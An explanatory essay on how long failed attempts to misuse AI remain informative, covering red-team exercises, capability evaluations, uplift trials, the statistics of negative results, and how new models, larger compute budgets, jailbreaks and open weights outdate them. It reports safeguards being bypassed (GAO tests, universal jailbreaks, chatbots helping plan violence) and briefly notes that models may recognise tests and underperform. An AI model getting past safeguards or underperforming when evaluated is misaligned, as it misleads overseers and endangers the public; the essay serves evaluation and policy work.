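# How long failed attempts to misuse AI remain informative

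## Failed misuse attempts and who relies on them

A failed misuse attempt is a test or a real effort in which someone tries to use an artificial intelligence (AI) system for harm and fails. For example, a reporter might ask a chatbot for malware and get nothing usable, or a company might test its new model and find it too weak to help with a weapon. Journalists, companies and governments regularly publish such failures, and many readers find them reassuring. But each failure applies only to one system, one method and one date, and AI systems change within months.

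In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that 5.2% of those who had leading chatbots completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not significant. According to Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, some readers saw confirmation that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that text cannot convey, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough yet. If hands-on skill is the barrier, the finding might hold for later models for many years, but if the models were the weak point, it may have been out of date before the researchers published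 it in February 2026.

### Five kinds of failed attempt

The least formal kind is the journalist's try-out. A reporter takes a publicly available tool, spends an afternoon or a couple of weeks on it, and writes up the result. The attempt fails if the harmful product does not appear or is too poor to use. In December 2019 the technology reporter Timothy B. Lee made a deepfake, a video in which software replaces one person's face with another's. As Lee (2019) recounts in *I created my own deepfake*, it took two weeks and $552, and the result was imperfect; Lee expected the technology to get better, faster and cheaper. It is often other news outlets that present a try-out as reassuring. The Daily Dot (2019) reported Lee's experiment as a sign that it "still isn't that easy to produce a convincing fake video". Lee's account accurately described the tools of December 2019, but less than four years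 later a reporter could send a two-minute clip to a company called HeyGen and get back a double that would recite any text. The capability "requires no specialized skill", according to Axios' *How to create your own personal deepfake* (2023).

Trials of chatbots more often test which requests the system will accept, and the results tend to be mixed. TechRadar's *I tried to use ChatGPT to create fake evidence* describes an afternoon's attempt in August 2026, in which the guardrails worked in some places and failed in others. Readers can quote such an article selectively to support either reassurance or alarm.

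A red-team exercise is more deliberate. A red team attacks a system on behalf of its owner or overseer to find weak points before a real attacker does. AI companies run these exercises before a release, and governments run their own. The target is usually a safeguard, which stops a model from helping with harm it could otherwise help with. One example is a filter that blocks answers about growing a dangerous pathogen. The attempt fails if the safeguard holds until the team stops trying, and the company can then cite the failure as evidence that its protections work.

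The result of a test depends heavily on how long the team keeps trying. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes a test by the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. In spring 2026 its investigators covertly asked the four most used chatbots for help in planning attacks. Each platform at some point denied a request, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got past all of these safeguards with common techniques and obtained a feasible plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. If they had stopped at each platform's first refusal, they would have recorded four failed attempts.

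Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, usually through structured tests. Developers, government institutes and specialist firms run them. A model fails if it scores below a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger protection. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through an example from cyber security, in which an employee at a power company or similar site, a programmer with no security training, might use a model to attack the employer. One possible threshold is the point at which the model can write malicious code that spreads between machines on the employer's network and that standard security software would probably miss. A model whose code any basic security product would catch falls below that threshold.

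Developers rely on these results more directly than on any other kind, because their release decisions depend on them. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the leading companies' trade body, describes the practice. A developer may show that a model lacks a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck to serious harm, or may simulate a large part of an attack and show that the model does not help. A simpler option is to show that a new model scores consistently lower than an older one that the developer already judged safe enough to release. This is sensible for weak models, but the new judgment depends on the old one. If the older model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, for example because users have since found better ways to work with it, the newer model's clearance is also in doubt, even though its test scores have not changed.

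Human uplift trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they already had. If 25% of a group with AI succeed and only 5% of a group with the internet alone, the uplift is fivefold. If both groups reach 25%, there is no uplift, even if the AI group found its chatbot helpful. A trial counts as a failed attempt when the people with AI do no better than the others. Research groups outside the AI companies run the large public trials. Forecasters and policy advisers are among those who rely on the results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 65 forecasters to estimate the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, before and after they learned the outcome of the 2025 laboratory trial. The outcome surprised most of them, but only 26 lowered their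 estimate, while 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Uplift trials are slow, so people have to rely on a single result for a long time. The trial run by the nonprofit Active Site cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to one of its authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Anyone who cites an uplift trial when deciding about a current model is therefore almost certainly citing evidence about a different one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* presents its finding as a "snapshot" and a baseline for later repeats.

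Finally, there are real operations, in which someone sets out to do harm, or does work that could lead to it, and either a company or government stops them or the effort has little effect. Nobody designed these as tests, so they have no comparison group. The account usually comes from the organization that stopped them, which can also cite it as proof that monitoring works. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company blocked them voluntarily and that there are no legal guardrails to back this up. The five cases are good evidence that the company catches some such work but poor evidence about how much it misses, since the report would not include users who escaped notice.

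### "Cannot", "will not" and "has not happened"

People who cite a failed attempt as reassurance may mean that the model cannot do the harmful thing, that it will not do it because of a safeguard, or that the harm has not happened. They often switch between these meanings without noticing, and chatbots' own wording adds to the confusion. In late 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten popular chatbots with questions about violence. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* quotes one of Claude's answers: "I cannot and will not provide information that could facilitate violence." Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, replied that it "cannot provide information about buying guns". Both replies use "cannot" for something the chatbot will not do. Where to buy a gun is common knowledge, and a model without the safeguard could very likely supply it.

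Saying that AI "cannot" help with an attempted misuse is a claim about ability. In the 2025 laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues tested such a claim using models without their safety classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), so these filters cannot explain why the AI group did no better. Claims of this kind go out of date when a stronger model arrives or people learn to get more out of an existing one. An attempt may also fail because the user lacks the skill. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) write that missing laboratory know-how is "often cited as a reassuring barrier", but they think this reassurance is mostly misplaced. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting within weeks, even without supervision, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual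 covers. How long a claim that the user cannot do a task stays true depends on which of those skills the task requires.

A claim that a model will not help with misuse can become false in an afternoon, even if the model hasn't changed. It holds only until somebody finds a way around the safeguard, or the company loosens or removes it. The GAO's covert tests show how quickly this can happen. A company that runs the model on its own computers can tighten the filter the next day, making the claim true again for a while. A claim that a model cannot help is much harder to restore once the model has gained the ability.

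Even if a type of misuse has not happened, a model may be both able and willing to help with it. Perhaps nobody with the motive has tried yet, or someone has and the harm went unnoticed or nobody traced it to AI. The lack of past misuse can stop being reassuring when someone new decides to try, even if no model improves and no safeguard breaks, and usually people find out only when the harm occurs.

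Mixing up the claims leads to practical mistakes. A tester who gives a model a dangerous task and gets a refusal may score it as an inability, which is why the Frontier Model Forum says a reliable test must distinguish capability limits from safety refusals. The confusion can also develop gradually as models improve. For some years, companies could cite biology tests on which models did worse than experts as evidence of inability. Models now beat experts on most of those tests, according to METR. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A company that said its model posed little biological risk before this change, and still says so, may now be basing that claim much more heavily on safeguards.

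### Versions, elicitation and open weights

A product name like ChatGPT or Claude covers a series of models, and the company can replace the model behind the name at any time. A failed attempt tests one model version, or sometimes several. In the laboratory trial, the AI group gained access to ChatGPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about six weeks in, so even this carefully run experiment does not describe a single version. Companies point this out when a result embarrasses them. Eight of the ten chatbots in the CNN tests were willing to help plan violence, and Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Google and OpenAI replied that they had introduced new models since. That is a fair reply, but it also applies to Claude, which refused most of the time in the same tests, because those refusals came from the versions available in late 2025.

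Even for a fixed version, the outcome depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and extra training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 at first appeared unable to play the video game Minecraft, but it played effectively once researchers built software around it that let it control the game. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, uses this case to explain that a negative result is hard to interpret because it may reflect either a real limit of the model or only the testers' failure to draw the ability out. Weak elicitation may also have affected the laboratory trial, where about 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph, although the models could read images and might have spotted a problem in a dish of cells. Whether this held them back is unclear, since Hong and colleagues found that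 people who uploaded more images did no better at growing cells.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose chatbot was among the ten that CNN tested, publishes its models this way. Users can run such a model on their own machines, retrain it to remove its refusals, and keep their copies whatever the developer later decides. Evidence that an open-weight model refuses to help with misuse therefore provides little assurance. If tests instead show that the model is unable to help, that result has to hold for as long as copies exist, against every elicitation method invented in that time. METR's proposal to run a large trial about twice a year, and to rely on quicker tests in between, therefore applies only where a company can still tighten safeguards after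 release.

Any report of failed misuse raises two questions: how much did the failure show at the time, and how much does it show now? A careful trial on a model that is no longer used may have shown a great deal then but may show little today, while a reporter's afternoon with a chatbot may never have shown much.

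## What a failed attempt shows on the day it is made

A failed attempt is evidence that a model lacks a capability only to the extent that the attempt would have succeeded if the model had it. Suppose a tester believes, before running a test, that there is a 20% chance that a model can produce working malware for a beginner. If the model lacks the ability, the test will fail. If the model has it, the test may fail anyway, because the tester wrote poor prompts or gave up too early. Bayes' rule combines the two possibilities:

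P(capable, given a failure) = P(capable) × P(failure if capable) ÷ P(failure)

If the model has a 20% chance of being capable and the test would reveal the capability half the time, the chance that the model is capable and the test misses it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The chance that the model is incapable is 0.80. A failure can happen only in these two ways, so it lowers the probability that the model is capable from 20% to 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 11%. If the test would reveal the capability nine times in ten, the probability falls to 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or 2.4%. If the test would reveal it one time in ten, the probability falls only to 18%.

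How much a failed attempt shows depends on the test's statistical power, which is the chance that it detects a capability the model really has. People who report failed attempts rarely give this figure. A tester can measure it with a positive control, by running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability and counting how often it succeeds. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the resulting rate, and without it nobody can judge how much the failure shows.

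The calculation above also assumes that the test never succeeds against an acceptable model. That is reasonable for many tests of ability, but a skilled red team may get something harmful out of almost any model. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failure then lowers a 20% probability that the model is unsafe to 2.7%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure lowers that probability only to 14%. Judging how much a failure shows therefore requires the attack's success rate against acceptable models as well as unsafe ones.

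### Counting failed tries

Often the testers don't know a test's power but do know how many times they tried. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all n tries fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3/n when n is more than about 30. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is 26% after ten failures and 3% after a hundred. Even 3% is high for someone who can keep trying, because fifty tries at that rate give a 78% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97^50).

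| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still open | Rule of three | Chance of at least one success in 50 further tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 14% |

The error bars that many AI evaluations use are badly misleading when every attempt fails. Their width is usually proportional to the square root of s(1 − s), where s is the observed success rate. When s is zero, the width is zero, so ten failures seem to prove that the model never succeeds. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other methods for small tests, including a simple Bayesian one that starts by assuming all success rates are equally likely. For ten failures, it gives an upper bound of 24%, close to the exact figure.

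Medicine has dealt with the same problem for decades, because small drug trials often record no cases of a rare side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical trials, advises them to ask how many patients a trial followed, for how long, and how thorough its methods for detecting side effects were. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. A hundred failed careless attempts give the same 3% bound as a hundred failed expert ones, but the bound from careless attempts applies only to the success rate of careless attempts.

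AI companies test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests and then release it to users who send billions, so their tests can miss rare harmful answers. A model that refuses a request once may still give a harmful answer if someone sends the request often enough. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the small probability of a harmful answer to each request instead of recording only a refusal. They used the riskiest of 900 requests to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Unlike real attackers, their simulated attackers did not learn from earlier refusals.

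### Tries that resemble each other

All these bounds assume independent tries. Testers often write a few templates and generate many variations of each, and if one variation fails, the others in its family probably will too. The standard correction divides the number of tries by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation within it. If a hundred tries come from four templates with 25 variations each, even a weak correlation of 0.1 makes them equivalent to about 29 independent tries and raises the upper bound from 3% to roughly 10%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that in the extreme case, where the variations within a family all succeed or fail together, each family counts as a single observation. The hundred tries then count as four, and the upper bound rises to 53%.

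An attacker's repeated attempts may also be correlated. A 3% success rate might mean that three prompts in a hundred always work and the rest never do. In that case, an attacker who picks one prompt at random and sends it fifty times has a 3% chance of success. The attacker would have to keep changing prompts to get near 78%.

An expert attacker chooses each message based on the last reply. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages, and regards counting the messages separately as the most likely way for evaluators to overstate their results. By the formula above, one failed trial is consistent with success rates of up to 95%, but it can still be strong evidence that a model is acceptable. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure is as strong evidence as about 4,400 failures on a fixed list of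 prompts, where each prompt would work on an unsafe model one time in a thousand and on an acceptable one half as often. When a model rarely misbehaves, a tester therefore usually gains more by improving the attack than by adding prompts to the list.

Even many independent attempts support a bound only for requests like the ones tested. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Most of those messages came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts match real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

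### Showing that a capability is absent

No finite number of failures shows that a success rate is exactly zero, so a claim that a model lacks a capability needs a threshold. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats the claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester assumes that the model succeeds at least as often as some threshold rate, and rejects that assumption only if the results would be very unlikely under it. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever claims that the model is safe. At 95% confidence, clearing a model takes 299 failures in a row with a threshold of 1%, and 2,995 with a threshold of 0.1%.

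A test this short can fail to clear a model that is far below the 1% threshold. A model that succeeds one time in a thousand has a 26% chance of at least one success in 299 tries, and the tester could then not clear it. A longer test can allow for a few chance successes but needs more trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential version, in which the tester checks the results as they come in and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough in either direction. When the capability is absent, this gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average. They also correct for testing several capabilities at once, since every extra test is another chance to clear a dangerous model by luck. Under the simplest correction, a developer who tests ten capabilities against a 1% threshold needs 528 straight failures on each.

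Applying these tools to published evaluation data showed that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered for the policy claims that accompanied them. The models may well have lacked the capabilities, but the evaluations could not rule out some success rates that the claims implied they had.

Kaur argues that a clean test result is strong evidence about common failures, stronger even than a single observed failure would be in the other direction, but nearly useless for rare ones. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. Suppose a regulator starts with a 20% suspicion that a model complies with 1% of such requests rather than 0.5%. If the model refuses all 520 and the prompts are independent, Kaur's method lowers that suspicion to 1.8%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the suspicion falls only to 16%. A regulator who starts from even odds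 and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need 915 clean trials to favor release when the worse rate is 1% and the better rate is half that, and 92,097 when the worse rate is 0.01%. For a harm like help with a pandemic pathogen, the larger number is probably closer to what matters, and no public test set that Kaur reviewed has more than 2,100 items.

### "No significant difference"

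Uplift trials produce a different kind of negative result because they compare two groups of people. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if AI made no difference. If that figure is above 5%, researchers usually report "no significant difference". This can easily happen even when AI helps a great deal. Suppose that in a trial with 20 people in each group, five succeed with AI and one succeeds without it. This is a fivefold uplift, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 9% of the time, so the result is not significant.

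Hong and colleagues calculate that the 2025 laboratory trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people in either group finished. Someone who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should still have given the doubling about a 40% chance after seeing the result.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two groups don't differ meaningfully. Before the trial, the researchers fix a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They declare the groups equivalent only if the whole range of differences compatible with the data lies inside it. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle search results, requires the 90% confidence interval to lie within five percentage points of zero in either direction. A small or noisy trial has a wide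 interval and fails this test, whereas in an ordinary significance test the same noise makes it more likely that researchers will find no significant difference and be reassured. For misuse, only the upper end of the interval matters, because the concern is how much a chatbot might help attackers.

Such a test needs many participants. If 5% of people succeed with or without AI, a trial needs roughly 235 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of five percentage points. That is about three times the size of the 2025 trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that most studies of this kind will be too small to have adequate statistical power, and recommends combining the numbers with qualitative observation of where people got stuck. This is sensible, but qualitative observation cannot put an upper bound on the uplift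 when the sample is too small to do so.

Choosing the margin is also a policy decision, and people will dispute it. European guidance on pesticides uses equivalence tests to check that a product does not shrink honeybee colonies by more than a tolerable amount. *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment* (2026) examines a proposal to compare treated colonies with the low end of the estimate for untreated ones instead of the average, on the grounds that colonies vary naturally and the existing criteria are too hard to meet. The change would make any given loss look smaller. AI developers who adopted equivalence tests would have the same incentive to argue for a wide margin.

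### What makes a test miss

Weak elicitation is the best-documented reason why tests fail to reveal what a model can do. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. The Naptime project then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, concludes that unless testers report how they elicited a model's capabilities, their claims about those capabilities are only claims about a testing configuration.

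Active safeguards can hide an ability completely. To separate ability from refusal, developers can test a model twice, once with its safeguards and once in a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) explain why neither test is enough on its own. If the helpful-only version fails at the dangerous task, the model may be safe to release even with weak refusals, but the developer will need stronger refusals for its next, more capable model. If the helpful-only version succeeds and the safeguarded version refuses, the developer might offer the model through its own servers but should not publish the parameters.

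The same researchers tested the idea on four models in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). They had no access to helpful-only versions, so they measured ability with chemistry questions mild enough to get past the safeguards, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of the mild questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%. A tester who had sent o1 only dangerous requests could easily have mistaken its refusals for a lack of knowledge.

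Companies' own reports have often left unclear whether a model was tested with its safeguards on. Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" from Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, but Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether Meta had tested it with or without safeguards. For an open-weight model, only a test without them would have been reassuring. Outside evaluators often cannot choose which version they test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators who can use only the public product face guardrails that hide the model's real limits, and caps on requests that may keep them from collecting enough data. Outside testing can also be rushed, as when two groups had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

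A test with unskilled users can also miss how much a model would help skilled ones. Beginners may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong, so their failure is weak evidence about a trained biologist using the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, describes a continuing debate over whether harmful capabilities mainly help novices or experts. If they mainly help experts, trials with novices have not tested the people who would benefit most.

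Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and perform worse or refuse more often than it would in real use. A failed attempt is then weaker evidence that misuse would fail outside the test than the test's record on other models would suggest.

### Whether failures can set an upper limit

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues from these weaknesses that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do. Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but when it fails, testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out its full ability. More training, better tools or a new way of prompting might let it succeed, as with GPT-4 Turbo. Breaking a dangerous task into parts and testing each one doesn't solve the problem, because a model that narrowly fails every part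 might learn what it lacks from a user's examples or instructions. Testers also check only for the dangers they have thought of.

With enough independent failed tries, a tester can push the upper bound on one method's success rate as low as the budget allows, but those tries don't limit what another method would achieve. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, gives a mathematical result that supports a similar conclusion. A finite set of tests can sometimes support claims about average performance across many settings, but tests of inputs and outputs cannot in general certify a rule that must hold in every case. "This model will not help with a nerve agent, whatever anyone types" is a rule of that kind.

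To prevent misuse, a developer needs to know what the people who might misuse a model could get out of it, not everything the model could ever do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that, as long as the model and its surroundings stay fixed, this depends on how the testers' labour and skill compare with the attackers'. A red team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try, and its members would be more skilled. If the team tries hard and fails, the lone terrorists will probably fail too. When outsiders publish better methods, the developer can repeat the test with them, provided the model is still on its own servers. The argument fails for an open-weight model, because no red team can match everyone who will ever work on it.

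Barnett and Thiergart accept much of this in principle. Testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training and the freedom to train it further for the dangerous task. But those advantages last only while nobody steals the model's parameters, and a red team that is better than amateurs may not match a hostile government. Barnett and Thiergart also thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 were missing important dangers or drawing out too little of what models could do. So the remaining dispute is mostly about whether a particular red team is good enough, and developers have given outsiders little evidence to judge by. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer half marks on this point because the developer acknowledges in its framework that others may put far more effort into elicitation,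 but does not show that its own tests are thorough enough to match them.

That framework covers the difference with a safety buffer, so that the tests trigger an alarm well before the model reaches the dangerous level. Any claim of inability needs a margin like this. *Safety Cases* (2024), on how developers might justify a release, uses the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. GPT-2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it is hard to rule out that later tools will make a model dangerous, so a developer has to show that its model falls far short. The GPT-4 Turbo result suggests how large the margin needs to be. A developer who set the alarm at 50% on that test would have assumed that a score of 5% left a comfortable margin, but better tools alone raised the same model's score above 50%. A low score is much stronger evidence of inability if the testers have already tried the strongest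 tools available and the model still cannot complete the early steps of the task.

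## The changes that put a negative result out of date

A failed attempt to misuse a fixed model remains evidence about that model under the conditions of the test. The result goes out of date when people use a different model, or use the same one in ways the testers did not try. Some of these changes, such as a new release, are public, but others leave almost no trace that an outsider could find.

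### New models and further training

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since 2023. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, the best models completed over 40%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The 2023 failures were by then no longer evidence that AI could not do such work.

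Reassuring findings about people's ability to spot misuse can also go out of date when new models appear. US adults recognise images from early versions of Midjourney as AI-made about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure is 54%, close to guessing. Both numbers come from a December 2026 entry in *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI's list of its findings.

Outsiders can easily see when a new model is released, because companies announce it. It is harder to tell whether a particular failed attempt would succeed with the new model. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, so someone has to repeat the old attempt to find out.

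A company can also train an existing model further and keep its name. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, usually costs less than 1% of the original training, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). This too can undermine claims that a model is unable to do something. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a simulated network that no model had solved before. An outsider may see only a new date in the version name, or no change at all.

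Developers can try to allow for such changes in advance. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro describes alert thresholds with a safety buffer. If a model stays below the alert level, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level either. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a basic difficulty with arguments from inability, which is that the developer is working to add many of the abilities that the argument assumes the model lacks.

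### Larger computing budgets

A model may succeed at a task it failed before if someone lets it work for longer. Testers usually cap the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, that it can use on each task. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its suite of narrow cyber tasks, which test particular skills such as finding a flaw in a website. On its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million and expects that models would still improve with more. AISI keeps the lower cap partly to make results comparable over time. It also needs the cap because, without it, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that a model completes at a stated success rate.

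The token cap makes a large difference. AISI estimated that the best models of mid-2026 could complete, with an 80% success rate, tasks that take an expert about two hours when capped at 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when capped at 50 million. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, since the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours. Even so, a report that a model usually fails at eight-hour tasks could be accurate at the smaller cap and badly wrong at the larger one.

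A token cap affects long tasks most because the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. AISI's range The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

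In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. If a developer had set its capability threshold at 20%, the model would cross it at about 14 million tokens, and a test at 2 million would not reveal this. AISI's average run at 50 million tokens cost only about $10. Testers find such budgets hard to afford because they need many tasks and many repeats, but an attacker may need only one success against one target.

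Extra computing improves results on some tasks but not others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with computing budgets far above the usual ones. Scores rose substantially in cyber security and advanced mathematics, but on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Newer models also gain more than older ones, so a cap that barely affected a 2024 model's score can seriously understate what a 2026 model can do.

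METR (2026) points out that a score alone is good enough when extra spending barely changes it. To judge whether that is the case, an outsider needs to know the budget and whether the success rate was still rising when the testers stopped. Many evaluations report only a single score at a single budget.

### Better tools and more practised users

Better software around a model can also undermine a claim that the model is unable to do something. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools, instructions and design of an agent built on one leading model, which raised the agent's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved agent also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that the earlier version needed. An earlier review by Davidson and colleagues found that most techniques of this kind improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase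 in training compute would. Outsiders can watch for new agent software and published methods, though a competent criminal group might never publish its own.

A negative result can also go out of date because users get better at using the same model. In AISI's laboratory studies, beginners who consulted a model more during an experiment were more likely to succeed. Using the model well may have helped them, or determined people may both ask more questions and succeed more often. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring what a person and an AI system can do together instead of examining the model's output alone, but the result would still depend on how practised the person is. The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial had eight weeks, and people who have worked with chatbots every day for two years might get more out of the same models.

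As users gain practice, a finding that a certain kind of user cannot do something becomes less reliable. This change is one of the hardest to see from outside. Guides and courses are a sign of it, but only a new trial with experienced users would measure it.

### Weaker safeguards

A claim that a model will not help with misuse is reliable only while its safeguards work. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak, a way past refusals that works across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. A single new jailbreak can therefore give users nearly all the help that a model had been refusing to provide.

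A company can accidentally weaken its safeguards by replacing a model, because a more capable model is not necessarily better protected. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. Outsiders can check for changes by looking for published jailbreaks and revisions to a company's usage policy, or by sending the old requests again. They may find no sign of a jailbreak if its discoverer keeps it secret.

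### Falling prices

Price mainly affects the claim that a kind of misuse has not happened, because an attack may be possible for some time before anyone thinks it worth the money. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of a given score fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later it cost $0.0004. The fall is steepest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later, so a finding that an attack works but is too expensive to matter goes out of date especially quickly.

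None of those benchmarks measures cyber attacks, but a comparison by AISI suggests the same trend. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28.

Cost per success, the measure Irregular uses, is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a run costs $85, roughly the price of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.5, and works one time in ten. Each success then costs $850 on average, and a 13-fold fall in price would cut that to about $65. Cheaper models also make larger computing budgets affordable. If prices fell 13-fold a year, then in about 14 months the performance that now takes 50 million tokens would cost what 2.5 million tokens cost today. Companies publish their prices, so anyone can follow this change.

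### The spread to open-weight models

Once an open-weight model gains an ability that only closed models had, users no longer need to get past a company's filters to use it. The closed model may still refuse, but that matters little to someone who can switch to the open one. This undermines claims that AI "will not" help with something, and claims that most people "cannot" do it because the company restricts access to its strongest model.

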